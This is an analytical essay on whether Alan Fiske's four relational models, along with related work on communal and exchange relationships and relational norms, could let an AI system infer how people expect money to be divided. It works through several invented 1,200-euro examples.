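# Can the four relational models tell an AI system which distributive norm a situation calls for?

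## The four relational models and the problem of dividing things fairly

Three people have received $1,200 together, and one of them asks an AI system, "How should we split this money?" If they are sisters and one has just lost her job, most of it might fairly go to her. If they share a flat and the money is their returned deposit, $400 each is the obvious answer. Business partners would expect shares in proportion to what each put into the firm. If the three are a commander and two soldiers, the commander may have the first claim, or at least the right to decide, along with a duty to make sure the soldiers have enough. The sum and the number of people are the same in each case, but the relationship differs, and the question doesn't mention it.

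The anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory would explain this pattern. Fiske argues that people in all cultures build their social relationships from four basic models: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. Each model goes with its own idea of a fair division. If Fiske is right, an AI system might be able to identify which model people are using and derive the right split from it.

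Such a system would be looking for a distributive norm, which is a shared expectation about how people should divide a benefit or burden, such as by need, by rank, equally or in proportion to contribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers who study norms treat them as equilibria of strategic games, held in place by self-fulfilling expectations. Flatmates split the electricity bill equally partly because each expects the others to do so. A distributive norm is therefore a fact about a group of people, whereas a principle of distributive justice is a claim about which division is right, whether or not anyone expects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that principles of justice differ in what they distribute, among whom and on what basis, and a norm has to settle the same matters. Flatmates who agree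 on equal shares still need to know whether unpaid bills come out of the $1,200 first, and whether the person who moved out in March still counts.

### Fiske's four models

Alan Fiske, a psychological anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, lived in a Moose village in Burkina Faso from 1980 to 1982. Fiske (1992), in *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, the standard short statement of the theory, traces it to this fieldwork, in which he kept finding the same four patterns in every phase of village life. John Bolender, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, says Fiske first synthesised ideas about norms from Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, then explored that synthesis among the Moose. The difference matters a little, because the village is weaker evidence for the categories if Fiske arrived with them partly formed. But much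 other work has accumulated since. On his university page, *Alan Page Fiske*, Fiske counts more than 275 scholars who have tested, applied or developed the theory.

In communal sharing, members of a group count as equivalent and draw on common resources without keeping accounts. Fiske's example is a punch bowl at a party, where nobody has an allotted share or tracks who drinks how much. Membership alone entitles a person to take, and an imbalance that lasts for years breaks no rule, but each member must also give to others who need or ask. In many hunting societies, the hunter who killed the animal ends up with less of the meat than many others. The Moose treated land as communal. When Fiske's family moved to the village, they could choose where to build, and no one expected payment. The distributive norm for communal sharing is need.

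Authority ranking puts people in a linear order, as in an army. Those above have privileges and duties of care, and those below owe deference. People of higher rank get more and better things, and get them sooner. The chief of Fiske's village took coils of rope from him without asking or paying, and kept a bench that Fiske had meant only to lend. Moose chiefs avoid markets because every vendor would have to make them a gift. But people at the top also owe protection and generosity, and the Moose openly acknowledge that a chief who isn't generous may lose all his followers if they have another leader to go to. Fiske distinguishes authority ranking from plain force because the people in it regard the order as legitimate.

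In equality matching, people keep track of imbalances and aim for equal shares, equal turns or like-for-like return. Members of a car pool, for example, know who drove last and how many rides each owes. A more elaborate example is the rotating credit association, common in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. At fixed intervals every member pays in the same sum and a different member takes the whole pot, until each has had it once. With ten members paying $20 a month, each pays $200 over ten months and receives $200 in one of them. Shares in equality matching stay separate, which distinguishes it from communal sharing, though the two are easy to confuse because both look egalitarian. Two friends eating dumplings from one plate are sharing communally unless they count out six each, which would be equality matching.

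Under market pricing, people go by ratios, such as prices, wages or shares in proportion to contribution. A partner who owns 30% of a venture and takes 30% of the profit is the relevant case for the $1,200. The name suggests commerce and greed, and both suggestions mislead. Tithes count as market pricing too. So does a university's practice of granting a sabbatical year after every seven years of teaching, an example that Fiske (2025), in *Meaning to Relate*, gives while insisting that none of the four models inherently involves selfishness or competition. (Fiske also matches the four models to the four classic scales of measurement, from sorting things into categories up to calculating ratios.)

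People can deal with one another outside all four models, and Fiske names two limiting cases. In an asocial interaction one person uses another purely as a means, as a sociopath does, or almost anyone under the stress of combat. In a null interaction people take no more account of each other than of a tree they step around. Most people have a null relationship with most of humanity most of the time. Bolender classes brute coercion as null, though Fiske's 1992 definitions seem to make it asocial. Neither case comes with a distributive norm. If a man asks how to split the takings with an associate he plans to cheat, there is no shared model for an AI system to find. Any system that sorted relationships by Fiske's scheme would therefore need a category for "none of these". *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, generates its scenarios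 from the four models and a null category, but leaves out the asocial one.

### Why the models need implementation rules

Fiske holds that the four models are innate, yet people do not divide things in the same way everywhere. The theory accounts for this variation with implementation rules, which are cultural rules that determine when, to whom and how a relational model applies, for example who counts as a member or what sets rank. Fiske later called the innate part a "mod" and its cultural complement a "preo", and neither can function without the other.

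Without an implementation rule, a model yields no division at all. Equality matching requires a like-for-like return, but it does not settle whether a hamburger repays a dinner of filet mignon (Fiske's example), or whether the return invitation should come the next day or the next year. The American Constitution applies equal representation to both chambers of the legislature, but the equal units are persons in the House of Representatives and states in the Senate, so the chambers are composed differently. Communal sharing varies just as much. Fiske observes that the Moose and Americans each seem to the other to have no privacy. Moose kin share living space, work, food and child care to a degree most Americans would find intolerable, while Americans in close relationships share private thoughts and feelings in a way the Moose would find inconceivable.

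Bolender's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes five kinds of implementation rule that Fiske has distinguished. The first kind fixes the domain, such as whether marriage is a matter of rank. The second identifies the people, such as who belongs to the group or who stands above whom. The third defines what counts as the same thing or as an honour. The fourth covers the signs by which people show what relationship they are in, like the bars on an officer's sleeve. The fifth is a culture's general preference for some models over others.

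These rules seem to matter a lot, judging by a Swedish study by Törnblom and Jonsson (1985) that Fiske reports. Female nursing students judged the fairness of three versions of equality (of treatment, of results and of opportunity) and three versions of proportional reward (by productivity, effort or ability) in a soccer match or a track meet. The particular version accounted for the largest part of the variation in their judgments, and which one they thought just depended on the sport and on whether rewards were being given out or withheld. The sample is narrow, but it shows how an AI system could correctly choose "equal" over "proportional" and still miss the biggest single influence on what these students considered fair.

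Culture can also change the norm itself. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1984 study in which Berman and colleagues asked Americans and Indians how to distribute a company bonus among employees. The Americans went by individual contribution and the Indians by need. Fiske can easily explain this difference as the Americans applying market pricing to the bonus and the Indians applying communal sharing, with both models existing in both countries. But then "employer and staff" is not yet a relationship in the sense the theory requires, and nobody can infer the model from the job titles without knowing the local rules.

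The theory also doesn't explain how people choose one model over another. Fiske listed this among the major problems for future research in 1992, and in 2025 he wrote that he still had no theory of how persons and societies make those choices. He does say that close kin tend towards communal sharing, people of different ages towards authority ranking, and peers towards equality matching, and that market pricing is most common in large, complex societies. He adds that members of a society typically agree very closely about which model applies. That agreement is encouraging for an AI system, because a convention that nearly everyone in a place follows ought to leave plenty of evidence. But that evidence would be about that place, so the system would have to know where its user was.

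### From a relationship to a sum of money

An AI system that relied on the theory would have to recognise the relationship, select the distributive norm that goes with it, and then compute the division.

People constantly recognise relationships from little evidence. *Inverse planning* is one model of how they might do it. It means working backwards from what someone does to the hidden states that would make the action sensible. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the idea from individual minds to pairs. If Alice and Bob walk to a Mexican food truck, an observer who sees how they share the food can infer something about how close they are, because people know that the manner of sharing depends on the relationship. A system advising on the $1,200 has to reason in the other direction, from the relationship to a division. Since it has no division to observe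 yet, it must infer the relationship from other details the user has given, such as a shared surname, a mention of rent, or the word "sir".

The theory's main support for selecting a norm is Rai and Fiske's (2011) argument that distinct moral motives, obligations and violations correspond to the four types of relationship. If the correspondence were exact, an AI system could simply look up the norm for each type: need for communal sharing, rank for authority ranking, equal shares for equality matching, and proportion for market pricing. Implementation rules make the selection harder, as the company bonus example showed.

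Even when the norm is known, the amounts can be hard to work out. The flatmates' case is easy. Suppose one of them has paid a $90 bill for all three. She first takes back her $90, the remaining $1,110 is split into three shares of $370, and she ends up with $460. The business partners' case is harder. Say they worked 60, 40 and 20 hours on the project and invested $1,000, $1,000 and $2,000. Dividing in proportion to hours gives them $600, $400 and $200, while dividing in proportion to capital gives them $300, $300 and $600. Both divisions are "in proportion to contribution", but the third partner gets three times as much under the second. Authority ranking is vaguer still. It implies that the commander and the soldiers should receive different amounts but, as Fiske concedes, leaves open how different. The sisters may not need to calculate anything, since one takes what she needs for the rent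 and the others do not write it down. An AI system that answered them with a table of percentages would arguably have moved them out of communal sharing by the form of its reply.

Keeping the steps apart is useful because the user sees only the final figure. That figure can be wrong because the system misread the relationship, chose the wrong norm for a relationship it read correctly, or measured contribution badly. Success at one step also does not guarantee success at the next. Wang and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare the replies of 15 language models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026. All the models were much worse at choosing what to do than at understanding the social situation, and six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments concerned behaviour. The conversations were role-played and did not involve dividing anything, so the result applies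 to the $1,200 only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on recognising relationships will split the money fairly.

Some attempts to make Fiske's scheme precise enough for a machine predate modern language models. *A generic model of dyadic social relationships* (2013) proposes a formal representation of relationships between two people and maps it onto the four models. There are four main views on whether Fiske's scheme is the right one to formalize. Fiske's own view is that the four models suffice, so a system that knows which model applies and how it is implemented locally also knows the norm. Critics of the typology reply that relationships are better described by dimensions, such as closeness or power, or by functions, meaning what people expect a relationship to provide. Others would say that no description of the relationship is enough to settle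 what is fair, because need, effort, prior agreements and justice also matter. The fourth view is that a language model may learn the norms directly from enough examples of people dividing things, without any such theory, much as most people do.

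## The view that four relational models are enough

Fiske thinks his four models cover almost all relationships, though they could help an AI system even if they missed some. He finds people using them to share meat, make decisions and explain misfortunes. In 2025 he still named the same four. If he is right, a designer can give an AI system a short, closed list of relationships to look for, and a relationship that resembles none of the four is probably a combination of them.

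Many scholars have listed types of relationships, and these lists are usually easy to extend. Fiske's is harder to extend because he gives each model a mathematical structure.

### The structure of each model

Fiske proposes that each model makes some comparisons meaningful and leaves others meaningless, and he uses four structures from algebra to specify which. In an army, for example, it makes sense to ask whether a captain outranks a sergeant, but not whether the captain outranks the sergeant by twice as much as the sergeant outranks a private. A buyer and a seller, however, can meaningfully say "twice as much."

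Communal sharing has the structure of an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (everyone stands in it to themselves), symmetric (if Ana shares with Ben, Ben shares with Ana) and transitive (if Ana shares with Ben and Ben shares with Chloe, Ana shares with Chloe). Such a relation sorts people into separate groups whose members all count the same, so two people differ only if they belong to different groups. The groups may change with the purpose, so people who share water need not share cooked food. Transitivity is the hardest of the three properties to satisfy. If Ben shares freely with both Ana and Chloe but Ana turns Chloe away, Fiske expects people to feel that something is morally wrong, and he expects the arrangement to be unstable.

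Authority ranking is a linear order. This too is transitive, but it is antisymmetric, which means that no two people can tie. It is also connected, which means that of any two people, one outranks the other. A firm whose heads of sales and engineering both answer to the director, but not to each other, is therefore not a single authority ranking. Fiske treats a tree of this kind as several linear orders, one along each branch. A linear order has no distances, so it can place a captain above a sergeant but not represent how far above.

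Equality matching needs addition and subtraction. Fiske gives it the structure of an ordered Abelian group. This is a set of quantities, including zero, that people can add and subtract in any sequence. Adding the same amount to two of the quantities never changes which is larger. In equality matching, the quantities are imbalances, and zero means the parties are even. Suppose Ben owes Ana one ride in a car pool. If each of them then drives the other twice, Ben still owes Ana one. Nobody could tell from that debt whether they met last week and Ana drove first, or have been exchanging rides for thirty years and Ana is one ahead.

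Market pricing adds multiplication and division. Its structure is an Archimedean ordered field, in which people can multiply a price by a quantity, divide a total by a number of hours, and get the same result whether they price a basket as a whole or item by item. "Archimedean" means that nothing in the market is infinitely more valuable than anything else. Fiske notes, for example, that some number of kola nuts is worth more than a horse. Two apples at 25 cents each and three oranges at 40 cents each come to $1.70, and a buyer can compare that total with the price of any other basket. People who can only match and count can't calculate such a total, so they would share out the apples equally and then do the same with the oranges.

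These structures correspond to the four scales of measurement that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in the 1940s: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Bolender's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the scales with school grades. A pass/fail mark only puts students into groups. A class ranking orders them, letter grades show how far apart they are, and percentages let a teacher conclude that one student did twice as well as another. Bolender tells the models apart by asking which changes would make a social difference. If every candidate in a debate gets five extra minutes, the debate is still equal. If every convict gets five extra years, the punishments are no longer proportional to the crimes, because a one-year sentence becomes six times as long while a twenty-year sentence becomes only a quarter longer.

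The correspondence is slightly loose. Adding 10°C to 20°C does not produce a meaningful temperature, because only differences between temperatures can be added. This suits equality matching, where people add up imbalances. A more serious limitation is that Fiske never showed that real relationships obey the axioms. He wrote that precise enough social data virtually never exist, and offered the algebra as a standard against which researchers might eventually test the theory.

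### Dividing 1,200 euros in four ways

An invented example shows how much the structures determine about how to divide money. Ana, Ben and Chloe have 1,200 euros to share. Ana worked 60 hours for it and needs 200 euros this month, Ben worked 30 hours and needs 300 euros, and Chloe worked 10 hours and needs 700 euros. Ben is the most senior, followed by Ana and then Chloe.

| Model | Ana | Ben | Chloe | What an implementation rule must supply |
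|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | 200 | 300 | 700 | Who belongs, and what counts as a need |
| Authority ranking | 400 | 600 | 200 | Who outranks whom, and how large the steps are (here 2:3:1) |
| Equality matching | 400 | 400 | 400 | What has to be equal, and whether old imbalances count |
| Market pricing | 720 | 360 | 120 | What counts as a contribution, and at what rate |

Choosing the right model matters because Chloe's share ranges from 120 to 700 euros across the four rows, and Ana's from 200 to 720. But no model by itself determines the shares in its row.

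Authority ranking determines only the order: Ben gets more than Ana, and Ana more than Chloe. In whole euros there are exactly 120,000 ways to do that, ranging from 401 for Ben, 400 for Ana and 399 for Chloe to 1,199 for Ben, 1 for Ana and nothing for Chloe. The amounts in the table come from weights of 2:3:1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe. These weights are an added rule that is rather foreign to the model, because weights are ratios and a linear order has no ratios. According to Fiske, this vagueness makes the model flexible, but it also makes shares hard to predict and can start quarrels that the parties cannot resolve within the model. In real hierarchies, someone usually resolves them by deciding. An AI system that recognised this relationship might do better to ask what Ben has decided than to compute the shares itself.

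Even equality matching allows more than one way to divide the money. The three could take 400 euros each. They could also draw lots for the whole 1,200, because Fiske counts an equal chance as equality matching, or take turns if they expected two more payments of the same size. People also try to balance the relationship, which may go back further than today's payment. If Ana received 300 euros more than each of the others last time, evening things up now means 200 for Ana and 500 each for Ben and Chloe. The three therefore need a rule for how far back to count.

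Market pricing by the hour pays everyone 12 euros an hour. If the three agreed that one hour of Chloe's work was worth three of anybody else's, the weighted hours would be 60, 30 and 30, and the shares would become 600, 300 and 300. The model requires a single measure of value, but people have to choose that measure by custom or bargaining. It may even be need, since Fiske's examples of market pricing include spending in proportion to "some criterion of merit or need". Dividing the money in proportion to needs of 200, 300 and 700 gives the same shares as the communal row of the table.

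The payments would then be the same even though the relationship was different, and the difference would show only if the facts changed. Suppose Chloe's rent were 100 euros lower than expected. People who divide in proportion to need would recalculate and pay out roughly 218, 327 and 655 euros. In communal sharing, Chloe would take 600 and leave the other 100 in the pot for whoever needs it next. So an AI system that saw only a record of past payments could not always tell which model had produced them, and it could make a mistake the next time circumstances changed.

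The communal division also works only because the needs happen to add up to 1,200. If Chloe needed 1,000, the three would need 1,500 between them. They could each take a fifth less than they need, which gives 160, 240 and 800, but that means calculating with ratios. Or they could cover the most urgent needs in full and leave the rest. Belonging to the same group doesn't determine which of these they should do.

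An equivalence relation doesn't contain the idea of need. If the members of a group are interchangeable, one could just as well argue for 400 each, because nothing distinguishes them. Fiske arrives at need differently, writing that in a group whose members feel that they are one, "my needs and your needs are the same thing". Equality matching has a similar gap. Someone who wants to stay exactly 100 euros ahead of a rival uses the same addition and subtraction as someone who wants to be even. Fiske noticed this and listed as an open question why people who attend to differences should want the difference to be zero. The algebra limits the comparisons that people can make but doesn't explain what they feel obliged to do after making them.

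### From a model to an obligation

Rai and Fiske, in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, try to supply that step. They start by observing that every relationship gives people chances to exploit each other. Relationships would collapse unless something held people to the models they share, so people must have motives to keep to a model and to make others keep to it. Rai and Fiske take these motives to be the core of morality. When someone breaks the model, that person feels guilt or shame, other people feel outrage, and apologies, punishment or the end of the relationship follow.

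Rai and Fiske name a motive for each model: Unity for communal sharing, Hierarchy for authority ranking, Equality for equality matching and Proportionality for market pricing. Each motive makes the model's distributive norm a duty, and the duties extend beyond dividing goods. For example, Equality also requires an eye for an eye, and Proportionality requires that punishments match guilt.

If this is right, the wrong division is an offence as well as a mistake. For example, an equal split would give Ana, Ben and Chloe 400 euros each. Under Unity, they should give what is needed, and keeping track of who took how much would be rude. Ana would be wrong even to mention the 60 hours. Under Proportionality, Chloe would be getting 400 euros for 10 hours' work, and if she had angled for it, Rai and Fiske would call that cheating. Under Hierarchy, the equal split slights Ben. Rai and Fiske cite a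 1953 study by the sociologist George Homans, who found ledger clerks upset that less important employees of their company received the same pay. The clerks otherwise considered their pay fair and didn't expect better wages elsewhere. Rai and Fiske conclude that people judge equal treatment to be fair only when they are using equality matching.

Hierarchy also shows why a motive may not determine how much each person gets. Ben is entitled to the largest share but also has a duty to protect the other two. If Chloe cannot pay the rent on 200 euros, Ben may be obliged to hand over some of the 600. The final amounts could then be close to the communal ones, or even in reverse order of rank, even though everyone is still following authority ranking.

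This account is descriptive. Rai and Fiske use the same four motives to explain honour killings and ethnic violence, and they argue that slavery could not have lasted without Hierarchy motives that made it seem legitimate. They say that explaining such practices does not mean accepting them. An AI system that identified an authority ranking among Ana, Ben and Chloe could therefore infer their distributive norm, but not whether Ben deserves the money.

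The account also gives the number four less support than one might expect. In a footnote, Rai and Fiske separate their basic claim, that morality is embedded in relationships, from the further claim that the four models are the foundations of morality. The basic claim could be true even if there were three models or seven. Studies showing that people judge the same act differently among friends and among strangers support the basic claim, but provide no evidence about how many models there are.

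### Why stop at four?

Fiske's main argument for there being four models is that other scholars independently arrived at the same types. Karl Polanyi, Peter Blau and Marshall Sahlins described four basic kinds of exchange. The sociologist Stanley Udy surveyed how societies around the world recruit people to work. Fiske had already concluded that his theory should apply to work when he came across the survey, and he found the four forms he had predicted in it. That is better evidence than examples Fiske picked because they fit.

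The match with Fiske's models is not quite as clean as it sounds. Udy also described a residual form, voluntary recruitment, in which people join a hunt if they want to. Fiske classes this as a null interaction, which is reasonable, but it is his own interpretation. Many of the other scholars he cites found only one, two or three of the four types. Fiske also admits that he could not make his models fit the categories of the influential social theorist Talcott Parsons.

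Fiske argues that people need all four models, although some economists and psychologists have tried to explain all social behaviour as a calculation of costs and benefits. This is partly because each model is bad at something, so people who had only one would be stuck whenever they needed another. Communal sharing saves people the trouble of assessing contributions, but it is open to free riders, and an army that made combat decisions by consensus would probably lose because it took too long to choose a strategy. Authority ranking is fast, but superiors may depend on their subordinates for information about what the subordinates are doing. In Udy's survey, people often used equality matching to bring in extra workers at harvest time, but never to organise the core workforce through a whole cycle of production. Markets can organise trade on a vast scale, but they don't provide enough roads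 or public health by themselves.

Fiske lists six features that a fifth model should have. People should insist that others conform to it, attack those who seriously violate it, and find the relationship satisfying for its own sake. They should use it in many areas of life and many cultures. Its structure should fit into the same sequence as the other four, each of which builds on the ones before, and something like it should appear in other animals. Fiske says that only his four models have all six features, but he offers the animal evidence for only "at least two" of them. By his own account, no other species uses prices and there is no evidence that any makes precisely balanced exchanges, so market pricing and equality matching would struggle to pass his test.

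The mathematics also allows for more than four scales. The measurement theorists Louis Narens and R. Duncan Luce identified a fifth in the same family, the discrete interval scale, which lies between interval and ratio scales. On an ordinary interval scale, one can multiply the unit by any positive factor and move the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a discrete interval scale, one can still move the zero point, but can multiply the unit only by a whole-number power, positive or negative, of some fixed number. If that number is 2, one can multiply the unit by 4 or 8 but not by 3. It is hard to picture a relationship with this structure, but Fiske took the possibility seriously enough to call for a systematic search, and wrote that such a relationship would be a fifth fundamental form. If no such relationship exists, the mathematical properties that the scales share cannot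 fully explain why people use the models they do.

Fiske makes some predictions that could count against his theory if they proved false. He predicts that children everywhere will begin to use the models spontaneously and in a fixed order: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching, then market pricing. He also predicts that if an accident stranded a group of strangers from different cultures, they would use the same four models to organise their decisions, their search for food and their signals for help. But he grants that nobody could show empirically that the four models explain all social behaviour.

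### Favre and Sornette's proof

In *A generic model of dyadic social relationships* (2015), Maroussia Favre and Didier Sornette of ETH Zürich tried to show why there could be just four relational models. They considered only what two people do to each other, not how people think about their relationships.

Two people, A and B, can each do X, do Y or do nothing, where X and Y are any actions that affect the other person, such as paying, feeding or hitting. With three options each, there are nine elementary interactions. A relationship consists of one or more of these over time. Eight of them involve some action, and each of those may be present or absent, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible relationships, including the one in which nothing ever happens.

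Favre and Sornette sort these into six categories by asking whether A and B do the same thing, whether either does nothing, and, if they do different things, whether they can exchange roles.

| What A and B do | Can they exchange roles? | Proposed match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing | Does not arise | Equality matching | Dinner invitations |
| Nothing | Does not arise | Null interaction | Neighbours who never meet |
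| Different things | Yes | Market pricing | Money for goods |
| Different things | No | Authority ranking | Obedience for protection |
| One acts, the other does nothing | Yes | Communal sharing | Help without counting |
| One acts, the other does nothing | No | Asocial interaction | Robbery |

The proof that these categories are exhaustive is short. The six do not overlap, because two actions cannot be both the same and different, and roles cannot be both fixed and exchangeable. Hence fewer than six would not be enough. The six also cover all nine elementary interactions, so any relationship built from those nine fits one category or a combination of several. Allowing more actions adds no categories. With three actions there are sixteen elementary interactions, but two people can still do at most two different things in any one of them, and the same questions sort these interactions into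 the same six categories.

All this is sound, but the number six depends on which questions one asks. If Favre and Sornette had also asked whether a return comes at once or after a delay, they would have had more categories and an equally good proof that those were exhaustive. The proof also doesn't establish that four of the categories are Fiske's four models. Favre and Sornette propose that separately, because the categories resemble the models.

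The resemblance can be tested on a customer who buys bread from the same baker every morning and never sells the baker anything. The customer always gives money and the baker always gives bread, in strict alternation. Favre and Sornette suggest patterns for detecting each category in data. Their pattern for market pricing is an exchange that runs both ways, with each party sometimes buying and sometimes selling. The bread purchases run only one way, which is their pattern for authority ranking. To an observer using these patterns, buying a loaf every morning would look like paying a chief for protection, and the observer couldn't tell whether the customer or the baker was the chief.

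Favre and Sornette stress that these patterns are not definitions. They define market pricing by whether buyers and sellers *can* change places, given the right goods or skills, and the customer might one day sell the baker some flour. This defence probably works for the baker, but it makes the category depend on something that may never happen and that an AI system could not observe in a list of payments. The defence is harder to apply to wages, which Fiske counts among the most prominent examples of market pricing. A supermarket may pay its cashier for thirty years, but the cashier will never employ the supermarket.

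The scheme also fits some family relationships poorly. It puts a parent's care for a newborn in the same category as robbery, because the newborn does nothing in return and cannot take over the parent's role. Favre and Sornette acknowledge that the category is wider than Fiske's asocial interaction and might be better named "unilateral". But Fiske treats relations with young children as typical communal sharing, however lopsided they are. Similarly, if one partner in a couple always cooks, the other always drives, and neither keeps count, the scheme classifies them as having two unilateral relationships, because neither returns the other's action in kind and they do not regularly alternate.

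One could repair this last case by describing both partners as "helping at home", so that each does X for the other from time to time, as communal sharing requires. But if we similarly describe the customer and the baker as each "handing over three euros' worth", they are doing the same thing in alternation, and their relationship becomes equality matching. The category depends on what counts as the same action, which is settled by an implementation rule. An observer would therefore need to know a good deal about the local culture before sorting relationships into the four models.

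The scheme may still offer useful clues for recognising relationships. Favre and Sornette had large records in mind, such as the logs of online games, and their practical advice is sensible. An observer should test for market pricing before authority ranking or communal sharing, and for the unilateral category last. A few missed turns should not rule out equality matching, since people are flexible and forgetful. The observer should also check whether individuals are acting for groups. If A attacks B, and B's friend C then attacks A, each pair looks asocial on its own, but the two groups are trading attacks one for one. An assistant that could see three friends' restaurant bills might reasonably suspect equality matching if they took turns to pay, and should keep suspecting it if one forgot a turn.

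The scheme offers almost no help in dividing the 1,200 euros, because it records whether people act and not how much they give. Favre and Sornette do hypothesize that what passes in each direction will tend towards equal value, because a lopsided relationship puts one side at a disadvantage and is unlikely to last. A leader's larger share would then be worth as much as the protection the leader provides. This would fill the gap in authority ranking, since Ben's share could exceed an equal one by whatever Ben's protection was worth to Ana and Chloe. But it would also put a price on rank, and Fiske holds that distances between ranks have no social meaning. If Ben's extra 200 euros are a fee for protection, it is hard to see what still separates authority ranking from market pricing.

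## The view that relationships need dimensions or functions

A parent can send a ten-year-old to bed, and a boss can tell an employee to work on Saturday. Fiske would find authority ranking in both relationships. But the parent has to feed the child whether or not the child does anything useful, while the boss owes wages only for work. Fiske can account for this by adding communal sharing to the first relationship and market pricing to the second. Some psychologists would rather replace the four types with scores for how much care, authority or exchange people expect in each relationship. They still think that what is right depends on the relationship.

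### Giving for need and giving for repayment

The psychologist Margaret Clark, who later helped develop one of these accounts, started with just two types of relationship. In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*, Clark and Mills (1979) distinguished communal relationships, in which it is appropriate to give a benefit because the other person needs it, from exchange relationships, in which it is appropriate to give a benefit in return for one received. According to *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, people in their experiments who wanted an exchange relationship preferred partners who returned favours, while those who wanted a communal relationship preferred partners who didn't.

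In a later experiment, pairs of friends or strangers did a joint task for a reward that they could divide equally or by contribution. The strangers typically used pens of different colours, which showed who had done what, but the friends generally did not. Clark, Mills and Corcoran (1989) counted how often people looked at lights that could signal either the other person's need for help or that person's contribution to a task. They predicted that people would watch for a friend's needs more than a stranger's, and for a stranger's contributions more than a friend's. *The Alliance Hypothesis* describes an experiment of this kind in which strangers frequently checked the light for contributions and friends did so much less often.

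An AI system could use record-keeping as a clue to the kind of relationship people have. If two people ask how to split a holiday bill and attach a spreadsheet of what each has paid since March, they are probably in an exchange relationship, although they might keep records simply to stay organised. Married people seem to prefer not to keep such records. The couples in *Ways of Giving Benefits in Marriage* (2010) considered giving by need ideal, and followed that norm more often than an exchange norm. Two years into marriage, couples who relied more on exchange were less satisfied. It is hard to tell whether relying on exchange caused the dissatisfaction or resulted from it.

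The distinction is less useful for deciding how much each person should get. "Exchange" covers both equality matching and market pricing, so it doesn't settle whether the strangers with the coloured pens should each take half the reward or divide it according to what each of them did. The distinction also leaves out rank.

### Four functions in varying strengths

The relational norms model, presented in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), turns Clark's two types into matters of degree and adds two more, making four cooperative functions. Care means helping according to need, without expecting a particular benefit in return. Transaction means giving benefits in return for comparable ones. Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, and mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner. Much of this list comes from the psychologist Daphne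 Bugental, who proposed a similar set in 2000. Each kind of relationship has a profile, which is how strongly a society prescribes or forbids each function in it.

Hierarchy cuts across care and transaction, so it can combine with either.

| | Mainly care | Mainly transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal authority | Parent and child | Boss and employee |
| No unequal authority | Close friends of similar age | Customer and seller |

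Mating cuts across them too. Long-term partners combine it with care, and a sex worker and a client combine it with transaction.

The table suggests one reason why authority ranking left the amounts so open when Ana, Ben and Chloe divided 1,200 euros. Perhaps rank often determines who decides, while another function determines the basis of the decision. A mother with 80 euros for shoes decides how to spend it, but she bases her decision on which child's shoes have holes. A boss decides on bonuses, but the staff expect the boss to consider their work. This doesn't explain every case, because the Moose chief who took Fiske's rope was entitled to it simply as chief.

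A profile can also represent prohibitions and differences of degree. According to Earp and colleagues, friends often avoid following a transaction norm, so an assistant that suggested billing a friend for a lift to the airport would be proposing something the friendship rules out. The label "communal sharing" would also count against billing the friend, but it would not show that people usually expect more care from a romantic partner than from a friend, which matters if one of them needs 5,000 euros.

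Four scores are still not quite enough, because they don't show who owes what to whom. Parents and young children have a strong norm of care between them, but most of the duty falls on the parents. Each person's role therefore needs its own entry.

AI systems in social roles raise a related difficulty. Earp and colleagues point out that someone who talks to an AI companion usually also has a relationship with the company that provides it. They compare this to a nanny, who cares for a child without expecting the child to repay her but works for the parents under a contract. A single profile for "the nanny's relationship with the family" would combine these two relationships, though they call for different norms. If the nanny and the child share a cake, who gets more may depend on need or appetite, but the contract governs the nanny's overtime. A system would therefore need a separate profile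 for each pair of parties.

### Predicting what people consider wrong

*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on relationships between people before it was extended to AI. Its participants, 423 Americans representative of the country in age, race and gender, rated how much each of 20 relationships should ideally serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). This version of the model had "reciprocity" in place of transaction.

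| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |

Some of these averages combine very different answers. The average for hierarchy between housemates is only −4, but the standard deviation is 63, so many of the Americans surveyed had definite views, in opposite directions, about one housemate being in charge.

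Earp and colleagues grouped the 20 relationships by similarity and found four clusters: sexual relationships, relationships of very unequal authority, relationships of reciprocity between equals, and family or other caring relationships. The clusters resemble types, but they don't match Fiske's four models. Customers and sellers are in the same cluster as housemates, although Fiske would distinguish market pricing from equality matching.

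Next, 1,320 other Americans each considered one of ten relationships and rated how wrong 12 everyday acts would be in it. The acts included an employee refusing a reasonable order and someone repeatedly checking their phone while their romantic partner tells a sad story. Although these participants heard nothing about functions, the first group's expectations predicted their judgments. The expectations alone accounted for 30% of the variation in average wrongness ratings, and ratings of how common each act was accounted for 8% alone. Combined with ratings of how specifically each act damaged one function, the two accounted for 63%.

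The profiles also did better than three simpler descriptions of a relationship: genetic relatedness, social closeness, and how much the two people affect each other. A model with profiles explained 69% of the variation, compared with 44% for each alternative. None of the three alternatives significantly predicted wrongness, so most of that 44% probably came from the other variables in the models. This is good evidence that closeness alone doesn't describe a relationship well enough. Earp and colleagues did not include Fiske's four models in the comparison, so the result isn't evidence against them.

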